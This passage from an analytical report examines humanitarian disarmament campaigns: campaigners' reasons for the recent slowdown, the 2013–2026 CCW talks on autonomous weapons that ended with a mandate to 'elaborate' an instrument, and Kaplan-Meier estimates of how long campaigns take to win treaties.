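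Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen use the same research to argue that a cause does not need to be prominent before a campaign begins. They note that depleted uranium, blinding lasers, autonomous weapons and explosive weapons all scored zero for prominence among disarmament NGOs in 2009, and write that campaigns on all four followed within a few years. They are wrong about two of the four, because states had banned blinding lasers in 1995 and the uranium coalition had existed since 2003. The uranium score instead shows that a campaign can work for six years without its cause gaining any prominence among the leading NGOs.

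The record makes campaigns look more successful and faster than they were. Leading NGOs tend to adopt causes with visible victims and strong evidence, which are probably easier to win, so a list of adopted causes will show a higher success rate than a list of every weapon that somebody tried to get banned. The measured durations are also too short because they count only from when a coalition forms. For autonomous weapons, that leaves out the nine years between academics' first warnings and the coalition's formation.

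How much this bias matters depends on the forecast. Other established coalitions are a reasonable comparison for predicting whether an established coalition will win a treaty. But a forecast of whether a new proposal will ever become law should also count the proposals that nobody adopted, and no complete list of those exists. The bias may also have weakened over time. If Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right that competition led NGOs to launch some later campaigns too early, those campaigns were less carefully chosen for their chance of success.

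### Why campaigners think progress has slowed

In 2023 the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) brought together 55 people from NGOs, governments, international organisations and universities, and interviewed campaigners. PRIO's *The Humanitarian Disarmament Roundtable* notes that Norway's foreign ministry funded the project, which produced five briefs in 2024 on the movement's past and apparent loss of momentum.

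Bosheim, Løvold and Marsh (2024), in *Navigating the Current Realities of Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns*, blame reduced funding, growing distrust of international institutions and polarisation between states. They write that organisations are "struggling for survival" and that the methods of earlier campaigns may no longer work. Gómez Triana, Kongstad and Marsh (2024), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Change on Humanitarian Disarmament*, emphasise that wars have become more common and more intense, and relations between governments more hostile.

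The fourteen campaigners interviewed for Harvard's 2026 guide gave similar reasons in more detail. Besides the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, they pointed to Ukraine's suspension of it in July 2025, which the guide calls unlawful, and Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty. Governments now cite national security to justify weakening these rules, and a frightened public is more willing to accept that. Funding for humanitarian work of all kinds fell by more than 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Campaigners also find it harder to get American visas and passes to UN meetings in New York.

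Some of these complaints are older than the events now blamed for them. Participants at a 2018 conference at Harvard Law School already described a harder political climate, limited funding and too narrow a group of allies, and they warned against applying the same tactics to every weapon. In 2017 Mary Wareham, then coordinating the killer robots campaign, said that funding was "dropping off". Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the recent aid cuts have probably made an existing problem worse.

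The dates support the claim of a slowdown. Among the treaties and protocols in the preceding sections, the longest gap between adoptions was about six years, from landmines in 1997 to explosive remnants of war in 2003. By December 2026, more than nine years had passed since the nuclear ban was adopted. But few campaigns have begun since 2011, so fewer would be expected to have produced binding law. The slowdown also cannot explain every failure, because the talks on anti-vehicle mines collapsed and the uranium campaign failed to find a sponsor while the cluster munition campaign was succeeding.

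The campaigners interviewed at Harvard gave several reasons for continuing. Hine-Wai Loose of Control Arms spoke of a moral obligation to people caught up in war. Isabelle Jones of Stop Killer Robots said governments still want others to see them as preventing suffering, which campaigners can use to influence them. According to the guide, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so existing law is worth defending even when campaigners cannot secure new law.

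Others expect conditions to improve. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch recalled older campaigners telling her that "it is a wave and it will go up again". The guide's examples are the cluster munition ban, which followed the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the nuclear ban, which states concluded while talks between nuclear powers were stalled. Both show that a majority of governments can agree on a treaty in a bad political climate if a few are ready to lead. They are less relevant to incendiary weapons and depleted uranium, because no government has yet offered to lead on either.

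## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks without a treaty

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since April 2013. By December 2026 it had been campaigning for thirteen years and eight months, three and a half years longer than the slowest successful coalition, the nuclear weapons campaign, took to win its treaty. In November 2026 most parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons wanted to open negotiations. Russia and the United States resisted, and the parties settled for two more years of work on a text that may not be binding.

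### From launch to disappointment, 2012 to 2021

The NGOs that formed the coalition in October 2012 wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. The ban on blinding lasers was an encouraging precedent, although those lasers had little military value.

In November 2013, seven months after the launch, the CCW parties agreed to hold an expert meeting on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the 2016 review conference, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, and have reconvened it every year since. The group was set up to discuss the weapons, with no mandate to negotiate rules for them.

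In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles create no new obligations. Treaty supporters could treat them as a foundation, while opponents could cite them as evidence that existing law was enough. By August 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 governments that had called for a ban.

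The review conference of December 2021 again gave the experts only a mandate to discuss. A group of governments including Norway, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland said in a joint statement, published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021), that the result of that year's expert talks had "disappointed us deeply". They thought the experts had made particularly good progress on substance but failed to use it.

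### A deadline of 2026

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked world leaders to negotiate a binding treaty and finish it by 2026, according to Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This gave the campaign a deadline, but unlike Canada and Norway in the earlier campaigns, neither of them could offer to host the talks.

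The General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four with eleven abstentions, and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A second resolution, in December 2024, passed by 166 votes to three with fifteen abstentions and set up informal consultations in New York. The United States voted for both.

In November 2023, the parties to the CCW gave the expert group a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This was the group's first three-year mandate, its chair noted in the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

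The talks had produced no treaty by September 2025, but the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had a draft. That month, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared it ready for negotiation. Britain did not join them. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* described a Russian or American veto as possible, "bordering on likely". The parties' annual meeting that November skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

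The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. American and Russian delegates had pushed to delete or weaken provisions that most others supported, which a person familiar with the talks described to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

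Armies had meanwhile begun to use autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) cites Ukraine as an example. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones but were not yet in wide use. The campaign could no longer ask for a purely preventive ban. It now wants states to keep meaningful human control over the use of force and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The draft text does not meet this demand.

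### Three timetables and a vote

Guterres's deadline and the end of the experts' mandate both led up to the CCW's review conference of 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on a protocol, with a draft due within a year. Four of the seven had been in the core group behind the cluster munition ban. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, expected the United States and Russia to push instead for voluntary measures, no firm deadline and a veto over the result.

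Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower timetable. The United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

| Proposal | Aim | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Negotiate a protocol | 25 days in 2027 |
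| Schialer (Peru) | Negotiate a protocol | 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 |
| United States | Non-binding agreement | Five years |
| Adopted on 21 November | "Elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is undecided | 2027 and 2028 |

On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

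A week later, on 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, which asked only for reports and consultations.

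The number of governments in favour depends on the question.

| Date | What governments had done | Number |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Called for a ban | 30 |
| September 2025 | Said the experts' draft was ready to negotiate | 42 |
| August 2026 | Said they would negotiate on the basis of that draft | Over 70 |
| August 2026 | Expressed support for binding rules | 130 |
| October 2026 | Voted to urge negotiations on "an instrument" | 163 |

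The rise from 42 to more than 70 in under a year is the clearest sign of growing support, because the question hardly changed. Stop Killer Robots compiled both the figure of more than 70 and the figure of 130, which is a running total of favourable statements. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, since "an instrument" can be non-binding. The 30 governments wanted a ban, whereas many of the 130 want a mixture of prohibitions and regulations, so those two figures are not directly comparable.

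### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia began with a dispute over procedure. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wanted to confine observer organisations to a slot at the end of the day, and to end that slot if any party complained that a speaker was being political. It was targeting the European Union, which had used its speaking time as an observer to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland, speaking for the EU, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States and Britain also objected, so Moscow and Washington were not working together on everything.

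Russia then blocked the review conference's agenda on its opening day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Delegates still discussed the mandate. A clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. By the middle of the conference, the campaign had counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

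*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold publishes through Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and part of his account relies on corridor conversations, but news agencies describe the same outcome. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets. Delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", which would mainly codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to understand the term.

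The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. Supporters of a treaty kept making concessions anyway. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, then dropped the presumption that it would be a protocol. The text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two on Saturday morning. Russia objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

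The parties adopted a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The legal news service Jurist reports that the group will draft the text first and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can therefore object to the content and then to the legal form.

The argument over wording reflected a disagreement about whether states need new law. Russia said existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms and national controls. Most governments replied that the drafters of the laws of war had not considered automated targeting decisions.

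### Progress or collapse

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had put a treaty mandate out of reach. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, whose office supports such talks, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Their roles gave both Thöni and Nakamitsu reason to present the result favorably.

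In August, the ICRC and Guterres had said that the conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules. The ICRC later said it regretted that states had not agreed "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, and the Associated Press reported that they "ran aground" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the outcome "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

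The wording of the last three mandates helps to judge between these views. In 2021 the parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked for the elements of an instrument, and in 2026 for an instrument. The group now has to produce a complete text, which is an advance. But the verb is still "elaborate", the consensus rule remains, and it has taken five years to get from possible measures to a text with no agreed legal status. The conference failed to meet the 2026 deadline or to give most of the parties what they wanted that week.

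The CCW's history gives some reason for optimism, because the United States came to accept a binding protocol on explosive remnants of war in 2003. But the draft rules on autonomous weapons would restrict weapons, which that protocol did not. The failed talks on cluster munitions are a closer comparison, and their initial mandate, to "negotiate a proposal", was stronger than that of the autonomous weapons talks.

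### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Supporters who stay in the CCW keep Russia, the United States and China in the talks and have an agreed programme of work, but they accept that any of the three can block them at the end of 2028. Even if the experts deliver a binding text on schedule, the campaign will have lasted more than fifteen years. Before the conference, Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW, and Pakistan told delegates that the decision would make or break the convention's credibility. Both remarks suggest that some governments were already preparing a case for negotiating elsewhere.

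Article 8 of the CCW offers a way around the veto on starting talks. A state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, he must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots recommended this option in August and put the threshold at 65. By its count, 66 parties had already said they were ready to negotiate, so losing two would defeat the attempt, although the 98 states counted in November suggest there may be more support to draw on. The larger difficulty is that Russia could still veto the finished protocol unless the protocol's supporters turned it into a separate treaty.

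A stand-alone process would avoid that problem. Grete Herlofson, the secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, said the weekend before the conference that she would be "very surprised" if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in the CCW. She urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. On the last day of an earlier review conference, Norway had offered to host the cluster munition talks, but reports of the final night in Geneva in 2026 record no similar offer for autonomous weapons. The two-year mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait.

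The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did on nuclear weapons in 2016. The October vote suggests that a majority might support this, since it drew 163 votes in favor, 40 more than the nuclear mandate received in the same committee. But those governments voted for talks in the CCW, some presumably because it includes the main military powers, and nobody knows how many would vote to negotiate without those powers.

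### A treaty without the main military powers

The campaign argues that willing states should go ahead without the others. In its August briefing, it said that if some refuse, "those that still value international law must undertake it nevertheless", both to protect civilians and to defend the principle that states can make rules for new weapons. It said that starting mattered more than the choice of forum. Herlofson's appeal to the earlier treaties relies on the same idea, that a ban can affect states that never join it.

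Sceptics doubt that the effect would carry over to weapons that armies want this much. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs concludes that the great powers put innovation, military advantage and status ahead of regulation. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in February 2026 that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" (CIGI, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*). China, Israel, Russia and the United States had just refused to sign even a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that methods copied from the landmine campaign suit autonomous weapons poorly.

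Much will depend on the European governments between these positions. France, Germany and Italy called in October for negotiations in the CCW, where a protocol could also bind Russia. Under a separate treaty, they would have to accept limits that Russia had refused, while Russia and Ukraine are both using increasingly autonomous drones in their war. Five countries have recently left the landmine treaty, and all of them border Russia.

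## How to calculate the base rate

Any base rate has to account for the four campaigns, including the one on autonomous weapons, that have run for more than a decade without winning a treaty. Leaving them out makes campaigns look quick and certain to succeed, but waiting for them to finish could mean never calculating a rate at all.

### Nine campaigns on one clock

Nine campaigns have a start date firm enough to measure from. For eight, it is the founding of their coalition, and for blinding lasers it is the Swedish and Swiss draft resolution of October 1986. For campaigns without a treaty, the duration is measured to early December 2026.

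| Campaign | Start | Treaty adopted | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | November 2003 | May 2008 | 4.5 |
| Landmines | October 1992 | September 1997 | 4.9 |
| Blinding lasers | October 1986 | October 1995 | 9.0 |
| Arms trade | October 2003 | April 2013 | 9.5 |
| Nuclear weapons | April 2007 | July 2017 | 10.2 |
| Autonomous weapons | April 2013 | None | 13.6 so far |
| Explosive weapons in populated areas | March 2011 | None | 15.7 so far |
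| Depleted uranium | October 2003 | None | 23.1 so far |
| Small arms | May 1999 | None | about 27.5 so far |

The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war belongs in the wider reference class but fits this table badly because it was only a partial success. A later test includes it, along with some failed proposals that also had no coalition behind them.

### Three answers from the same nine cases

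The simplest method is to average the successful campaigns. The five treaties took 38.1 years in total, a mean of 7.6 years. This mean is misleading for forecasting a campaign whose outcome is still open, because it leaves out the four unfinished campaigns, all of which have already run longer than the slowest successful one. Even if all four produced treaties this month, the average across the nine campaigns would be 13.1 years, so the true average cannot be lower than that.

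Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know how long those patients have survived so far, but not how long they will live. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method for using such incomplete records, and it works equally well for campaigns. A campaign without a treaty is a censored case, meaning its final duration is unknown but is at least its current age.

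The Kaplan-Meier estimate gives the share of campaigns that still have no treaty after a given number of years. The calculation stops at each age at which a campaign won. At each stop, *n* is the number of campaigns still in the running just before that point, and *d* is the number that won at it. The share without a treaty after *t* years is then the product of all the fractions up to that age:

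S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × (1 − d₃/n₃) …

A censored campaign counts towards *n* only up to its current age. After that it drops out, counting as neither a success nor a failure.

| Years since start | Treaty | Campaigns in the running | Share still without a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Cluster munitions | 9 | 8/9, or 89% |
| 4.9 | Landmines | 8 | 7/9, or 78% |
| 9.0 | Blinding lasers | 7 | 6/9, or 67% |
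| 9.5 | Arms trade | 6 | 5/9, or 56% |
| 10.2 | Nuclear weapons | 5 | 4/9, or 44% |

By this estimate, two of the nine campaigns (22%) had a treaty by year five and four (44%) by year ten. The median, the age by which at least half had succeeded, is 10.2 years. Plain counting gives the same figures here because every unfinished campaign has already run at least as long as the slowest successful one took. The two methods give different results in several of the tests below.

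The estimate stays at 44% from 10.2 years until the record ends at about 27.5 years because none of the four remaining campaigns has succeeded yet. This does not mean that 44% of campaigns never succeed.

You can update the same figures for a campaign that is already under way. Seven campaigns had no treaty after five years, and two of them had one by year ten. Of the remaining five, only the campaign on nuclear weapons won a treaty soon afterwards.

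The third calculation divides the number of treaties by the total years of campaigning. The nine campaigns have run for 118 years between them and produced five treaties, a rate of about 4.2% a year. A forecaster can apply this rate to any period, but it assumes that a campaign is as likely to succeed in its twentieth year as in its fourth. At a constant 4.2%, 19% of campaigns would succeed within five years and 35% within ten, with a median of about 16 years. The actual campaigns succeeded at a higher rate than this early on and a lower rate later.

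| Age of campaign | Campaign-years | Treaties | Treaties per 100 campaign-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five years | 44.4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Years five to ten | 33.5 | 2 | 6.0 |
| After ten years | 40.1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Older campaigns seem to do worse, but the evidence is weak. The four remaining campaigns have spent a combined 39 years past the nuclear campaign's 10.2-year mark without winning a treaty. At a rate of 4.2% a year, we would expect them to have won between one and two, and the chance of winning none is about one in five. The pattern could be luck, or it could be that easier causes win first, so the campaigns that last longest are the harder ones.

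### How uncertain the figures are

Five successes in nine is 56%. The 95% interval around that share, calculated with Wilson's formula for small samples, runs from about 27% to 81%. A more cautious formula gives 21% to 86%. The interval for the annual rate is also wide, from about 1.4% to 9.9%. So nine cases are enough to rule out that nearly all such campaigns succeed within a couple of decades, or that almost none do, but not much else.

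Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formulas treat the nine campaigns as independent, but the same NGOs ran several of them.

The formulas also assume that conditions stayed the same. Of the seven campaigns that began by 2007, five won a treaty. Neither of the two that began later has won one, and both have already taken longer than any of the five successful campaigns. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the campaigners' view that progress has slowed.

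### How much the choices matter

Several of the choices behind these figures could reasonably have been different. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Treaties / cases | Mean of successes (years) | Treaty by year 5 | Treaty by year 10 | Median (years) | Treaties per 100 campaign-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 / 9 | 7.6 | 22% | 44% | 10.2 | 4.2 |
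| Blinding lasers from May 1995 | 5 / 9 | 5.9 | 33% | 44% | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Blinding lasers from 1973 | 5 / 9 | 10.2 | 22% | 33% | 22 | 3.8 |
| Nuclear weapons from 1946 | 5 / 9 | 19.9 | 22% | 44% | 71 | 2.8 |
| Nuclear weapons from April 2012 | 5 / 9 | 6.6 | 22% | 56% | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| Cluster munitions from December 1999 | 5 / 9 | 8.4 | 11% | 44% | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| Explosive remnants of war added | 6 / 10 | 6.9 | 30% | 50% | 9.5 | 5.0 |
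| Explosive remnants and three failed efforts added | 6 / 13 | 6.9 | 23% | 38% | Not reached | 3.4 |
| Political texts count as successes | 7 / 9 | 7.4 | 33% | 56% | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Clock stops at entry into force | 5 / 9 | 10.0 | 0% | 22% | 13.7 | 3.9 |
| Small arms and arms trade merged | 5 / 8 | 8.5 | 25% | 38% | 10.2 | 5.3 |

The start date for blinding lasers is the most debatable. Counting from Human Rights Watch's report of May 1995 cuts the mean time for successful campaigns by more than a year and a half but leaves the median unchanged, because the laser campaign was already in the faster half. One could also count from Sweden's first proposal in 1973, since Sweden raised the subject again when states first negotiated the CCW (Stop Killer Robots, 2014).

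Counting the laser campaign from 1973 also shows how the Kaplan-Meier estimate treats censored cases. After 10.2 years, four campaigns would have won and 56% would still have no treaty. Autonomous weapons and explosive weapons then drop out of the calculation at 13.6 and 15.7 years, leaving three campaigns. The laser campaign's win at about 22 years therefore cuts the share without a treaty by a third, to 37%. Changing this one start date raises the median from 10.2 years to about 22.

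Dating nuclear abolition from the General Assembly's first resolution in 1946 makes the median 71 years. No other campaign has run that long, so the nuclear campaign is the only case left in the calculation when its treaty arrives. This makes the median unsuitable for forecasting. The share of campaigns with a treaty by year ten stays at 44%, because the nuclear campaign took more than ten years from either start date.

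The cluster munitions campaign could also be dated from December 1999, when Human Rights Watch called for a worldwide moratorium. The coalition, too, began in 2003 by asking for a moratorium, not a ban, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. Counting from 1999 instead of 2003 lengthens the campaign from 4.5 years to 8.5.

The five-year figure is the most fragile in the table because it rests on two campaigns that took just under five years, and small changes to their start dates would push both over. NGOs agreed to campaign together on cluster munitions at a meeting in Ireland in April 2003, seven months before the coalition's launch. Counting from that meeting would make the campaign 5.1 years long. The landmine NGOs had been discussing a joint effort since 1991, according to the Nobel Prize's *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1997), and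 counting from then adds about a year. With both changes, no campaign would have won a treaty within five years.

Adding the protocol on explosive remnants of war improves every figure slightly, because it took only about three years. But it would be inconsistent to add efforts without a coalition only when they succeeded. Anti-vehicle mines and incendiary weapons also had formal proposals and no coalition, and neither has produced new law. The project on toxic remnants of war hasn't either. With all four added, seven of the thirteen efforts have failed so far, so the median time to binding law across all thirteen is undefined.

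The thirteen-case row counts the anti-vehicle mine effort as still without a treaty after 26 years, although the talks collapsed in 2006. The effort stays in the calculation after that point because the Kaplan-Meier method assumes that cases which drop out had the same prospects as those that remain, and an effort that governments have abandoned clearly has worse prospects.

Counting political texts as successes adds the 2001 programme on small arms and the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons. The number of successes rises from five to seven, and the annual rate nearly doubles. The median falls by less than a year because the explosive weapons declaration took 11.6 years, longer than any of the treaties. This broader count is suitable for forecasting whether governments will agree to anything at all, but not whether they will agree to binding law.

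Measuring until entry into force adds between one and a half and four years to each successful campaign. The landmine treaty then takes 6.4 years and the nuclear treaty 13.7. No treaty is in force within five years, and only the landmine and cluster munition treaties are within ten. This measure is more useful for readers who care when obligations begin.

Control Arms grew out of the older small arms network, so the two can also be counted as one campaign, which ran from May 1999 to April 2013 and won a treaty after 13.9 years. Dropping the small arms network and keeping Control Arms instead gives a treaty by year ten in four of eight cases (50%) and a median of 9.5 years. Merging them seems fairer, because the years the network spent on its failed first approach were part of the time it took to get the treaty.

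The share of campaigns with a treaty by year ten is the steadiest of these measures. It stays between 33% and 56% in every version of the calculation except the one that measures time to entry into force. The mean time among successful campaigns ranges from 5.9 to 19.9 years, and the median can change by decades or not exist at all. A forecaster who needs one number should probably use the ten-year share, which is somewhere between a third and a half.

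### Before and after the negotiating mandate

A new campaign usually has no negotiating mandate, and winning one takes up most of the campaign. Each successful campaign can be divided into the time before and after states committed to negotiate.

| Treaty | Mandate | Months before | Months after | Share of time before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | October 1996 | 48 | 11 | 81% |
| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | 39 | 15 | 72% |
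| Blinding lasers | August 1994 | 94 | 14 | 87% |
| Arms trade | December 2009 | 74 | 40 | 65% |
| Nuclear weapons | December 2016 | 116 | 6 | 95% |
| Average | | 74 | 17 | 81% |

Only the arms trade and nuclear campaigns had a formal mandate, which came from the General Assembly. For the other campaigns, the date used is that of the nearest equivalent. For landmines, this is Canada's invitation to return and sign a treaty. For cluster munitions, it is the *Oslo Declaration* (Oslo Conference on Cluster Munitions, 2007), because Norway's announcement three months earlier committed only Norway.

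The negotiations on blinding lasers have no clear start date. The table uses August 1994, when the government experts preparing the CCW review conference discussed these weapons. Counting from the opening of the conference in September 1995 would make the negotiations less than three weeks long.

On average, the five campaigns took just over six years to get a mandate and less than a year and a half to negotiate. The time to a mandate ranged from 39 to 116 months, a spread of 77 months. Negotiating times had a spread of 34 months, mostly because of the arms trade talks. The other four negotiations took between six and fifteen months.

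The same division helps explain the failures. None of the four unfinished campaigns has had a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The November 2026 decision on autonomous weapons was to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided status, which falls short of a negotiating mandate. Two of the nine campaigns had a mandate by year five, and five had one by year ten. All five went on to win treaties.

A mandate does not guarantee binding law. The CCW's talks on cluster munitions had a mandate and failed after four years. Five cases are also a small sample, and the 95% interval for five successes out of five reaches down to 57%.

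Getting a mandate sooner would not necessarily help either. Governments tend to agree to negotiate once they expect to finish, so much of the work of reaching agreement happens before the mandate, as it did for the nuclear ban. A mandate adopted before that work was done might have led to longer or unsuccessful talks.

A forecaster should therefore use different figures at different stages. For an issue without a mandate, the starting point is the ten-year share of a third to a half. Once willing states have agreed to negotiate binding law, past cases suggest they will produce a text within one to three and a half years.

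### What studies of treaties in general add

Political scientists have measured how long states take to negotiate treaties of all kinds, and their samples are much larger. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a dataset of 170 multilateral agreements in several fields. The dataset records how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

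Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 agreements to find out what affects how long negotiations take. The two datasets are nearly the same size and share an author, so they are probably versions of the same collection rather than independent evidence.

Simonelli found that when an intergovernmental organisation makes the first proposal, negotiations take longer for security agreements and less time for agreements on other subjects. Weapons treaties are presumably security agreements in this sense, even when campaigners present them as humanitarian. In the successful campaigns, however, governments wrote the drafts that led to the treaty, as Austria did for landmines, so the finding does not explain much about them.

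*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023) calculates from Simonelli's data that the average time from first written proposal to signature was 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 and 3.2 years for security agreements proposed by a great power. Guest uses these averages, with other data, to forecast how long an AI agreement would take.

These averages are far below the 7.6 years of the successful humanitarian campaigns, but Simonelli's count starts later, once a government or organisation has made a written proposal. The closest equivalent for the humanitarian treaties is the period after the mandate, which averaged 1.4 years.

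Two of the treaties can be timed using a measure close to Simonelli's. Austria circulated its draft landmine treaty within weeks of Canada's invitation in October 1996, and the treaty opened for signature on 3 December 1997, according to UNODA's *Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*. That took about thirteen months. The organisers of the cluster munition talks introduced a draft in Lima in May 2007, and the treaty opened for signature in December 2008, about eighteen months later. Both took much less time than the general average. By the same measure, however, the ban on blinding lasers could have taken nine years, counting from the 1986 resolution, or nine months, counting from the chairman's draft of January 1995. The larger datasets must contain many such judgements.

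In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on different subjects, those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. In theory, this is because governments bargain harder when they will be bound by the result for longer. A time limit therefore speeds up negotiations but makes the agreement less durable.

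Talks on three of the four treaties (landmine, cluster munition, arms trade and nuclear) finished within fifteen months of the mandate, even though all four treaties are of unlimited duration and this finding would lead one to expect slow talks. The most likely reason is that in those three the governments most opposed to a treaty had stayed outside the talks or had no vote, which probably matters more than the length of the commitment. The comparison also doesn't establish that time limits speed up talks, because negotiators choose whether to include one and may do so more often on subjects where agreement is easy anyway.

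Even if a time limit had halved the bargaining, which averaged seventeen months, it would have saved the successful campaigns only eight to nine months out of more than seven and a half years. A time limit would also have weakened the bans campaigners wanted, since a ban that expires gives governments a reason to keep the weapons in reserve.

A more serious limitation for forecasting is that all these datasets include only agreements that states concluded and omit proposals that did not lead to one. Among the nine campaigns, for example, keeping only the five that succeeded would raise the success rate from 56% to 100% and remove two thirds of the years that campaigners spent trying.

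Guest looked for data on the share of proposed agreements that states eventually conclude, found none, and was more than 90% confident that nobody had published a good dataset. Researchers have counted failed talks in narrower fields such as trade, but failed proposals are generally hard to collect because many leave no formal record.

The averages therefore indicate how long a successful negotiation is likely to last, but not whether a negotiation will begin or succeed. Anyone who had applied the 2.9-year average to the depleted uranium campaign at its launch in October 2003 would have expected a treaty by autumn 2006, but there is still no such treaty.

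## Endorsement counts, sponsor governments and incidents as early signals

Between a third and a half of campaigns had a treaty by their tenth year, and forecasters would like to identify such campaigns early. Campaigners and scholars usually look at how many governments support a treaty, whether one of them has taken the lead, and whether a war has drawn attention to the weapon. A useful signal appears well before the treaty, is present in most successful campaigns and is absent from most failed ones. None of these signals meets all three conditions. The best is a sponsor government that sets a deadline outside a consensus forum. No failed campaign has had one, but in successful campaigns it appeared only in the last eighteen months before the treaty.

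### More endorsements did not bring faster treaties

The table shows how many states were on record in support when talks on each weapon began or when other states refused them. Where no government proposed treaty talks, it gives the count from a prominent UN vote or declaration.

| Campaign | Date | States | What they had done | Time to treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | January 1995 | 25 | Supported a protocol | 9 months |
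| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | 46 | Promised a treaty by the end of 2008 | 15 months |
| Landmines | October 1996 | About 50 | Called for a ban treaty as early as possible | 11 months |
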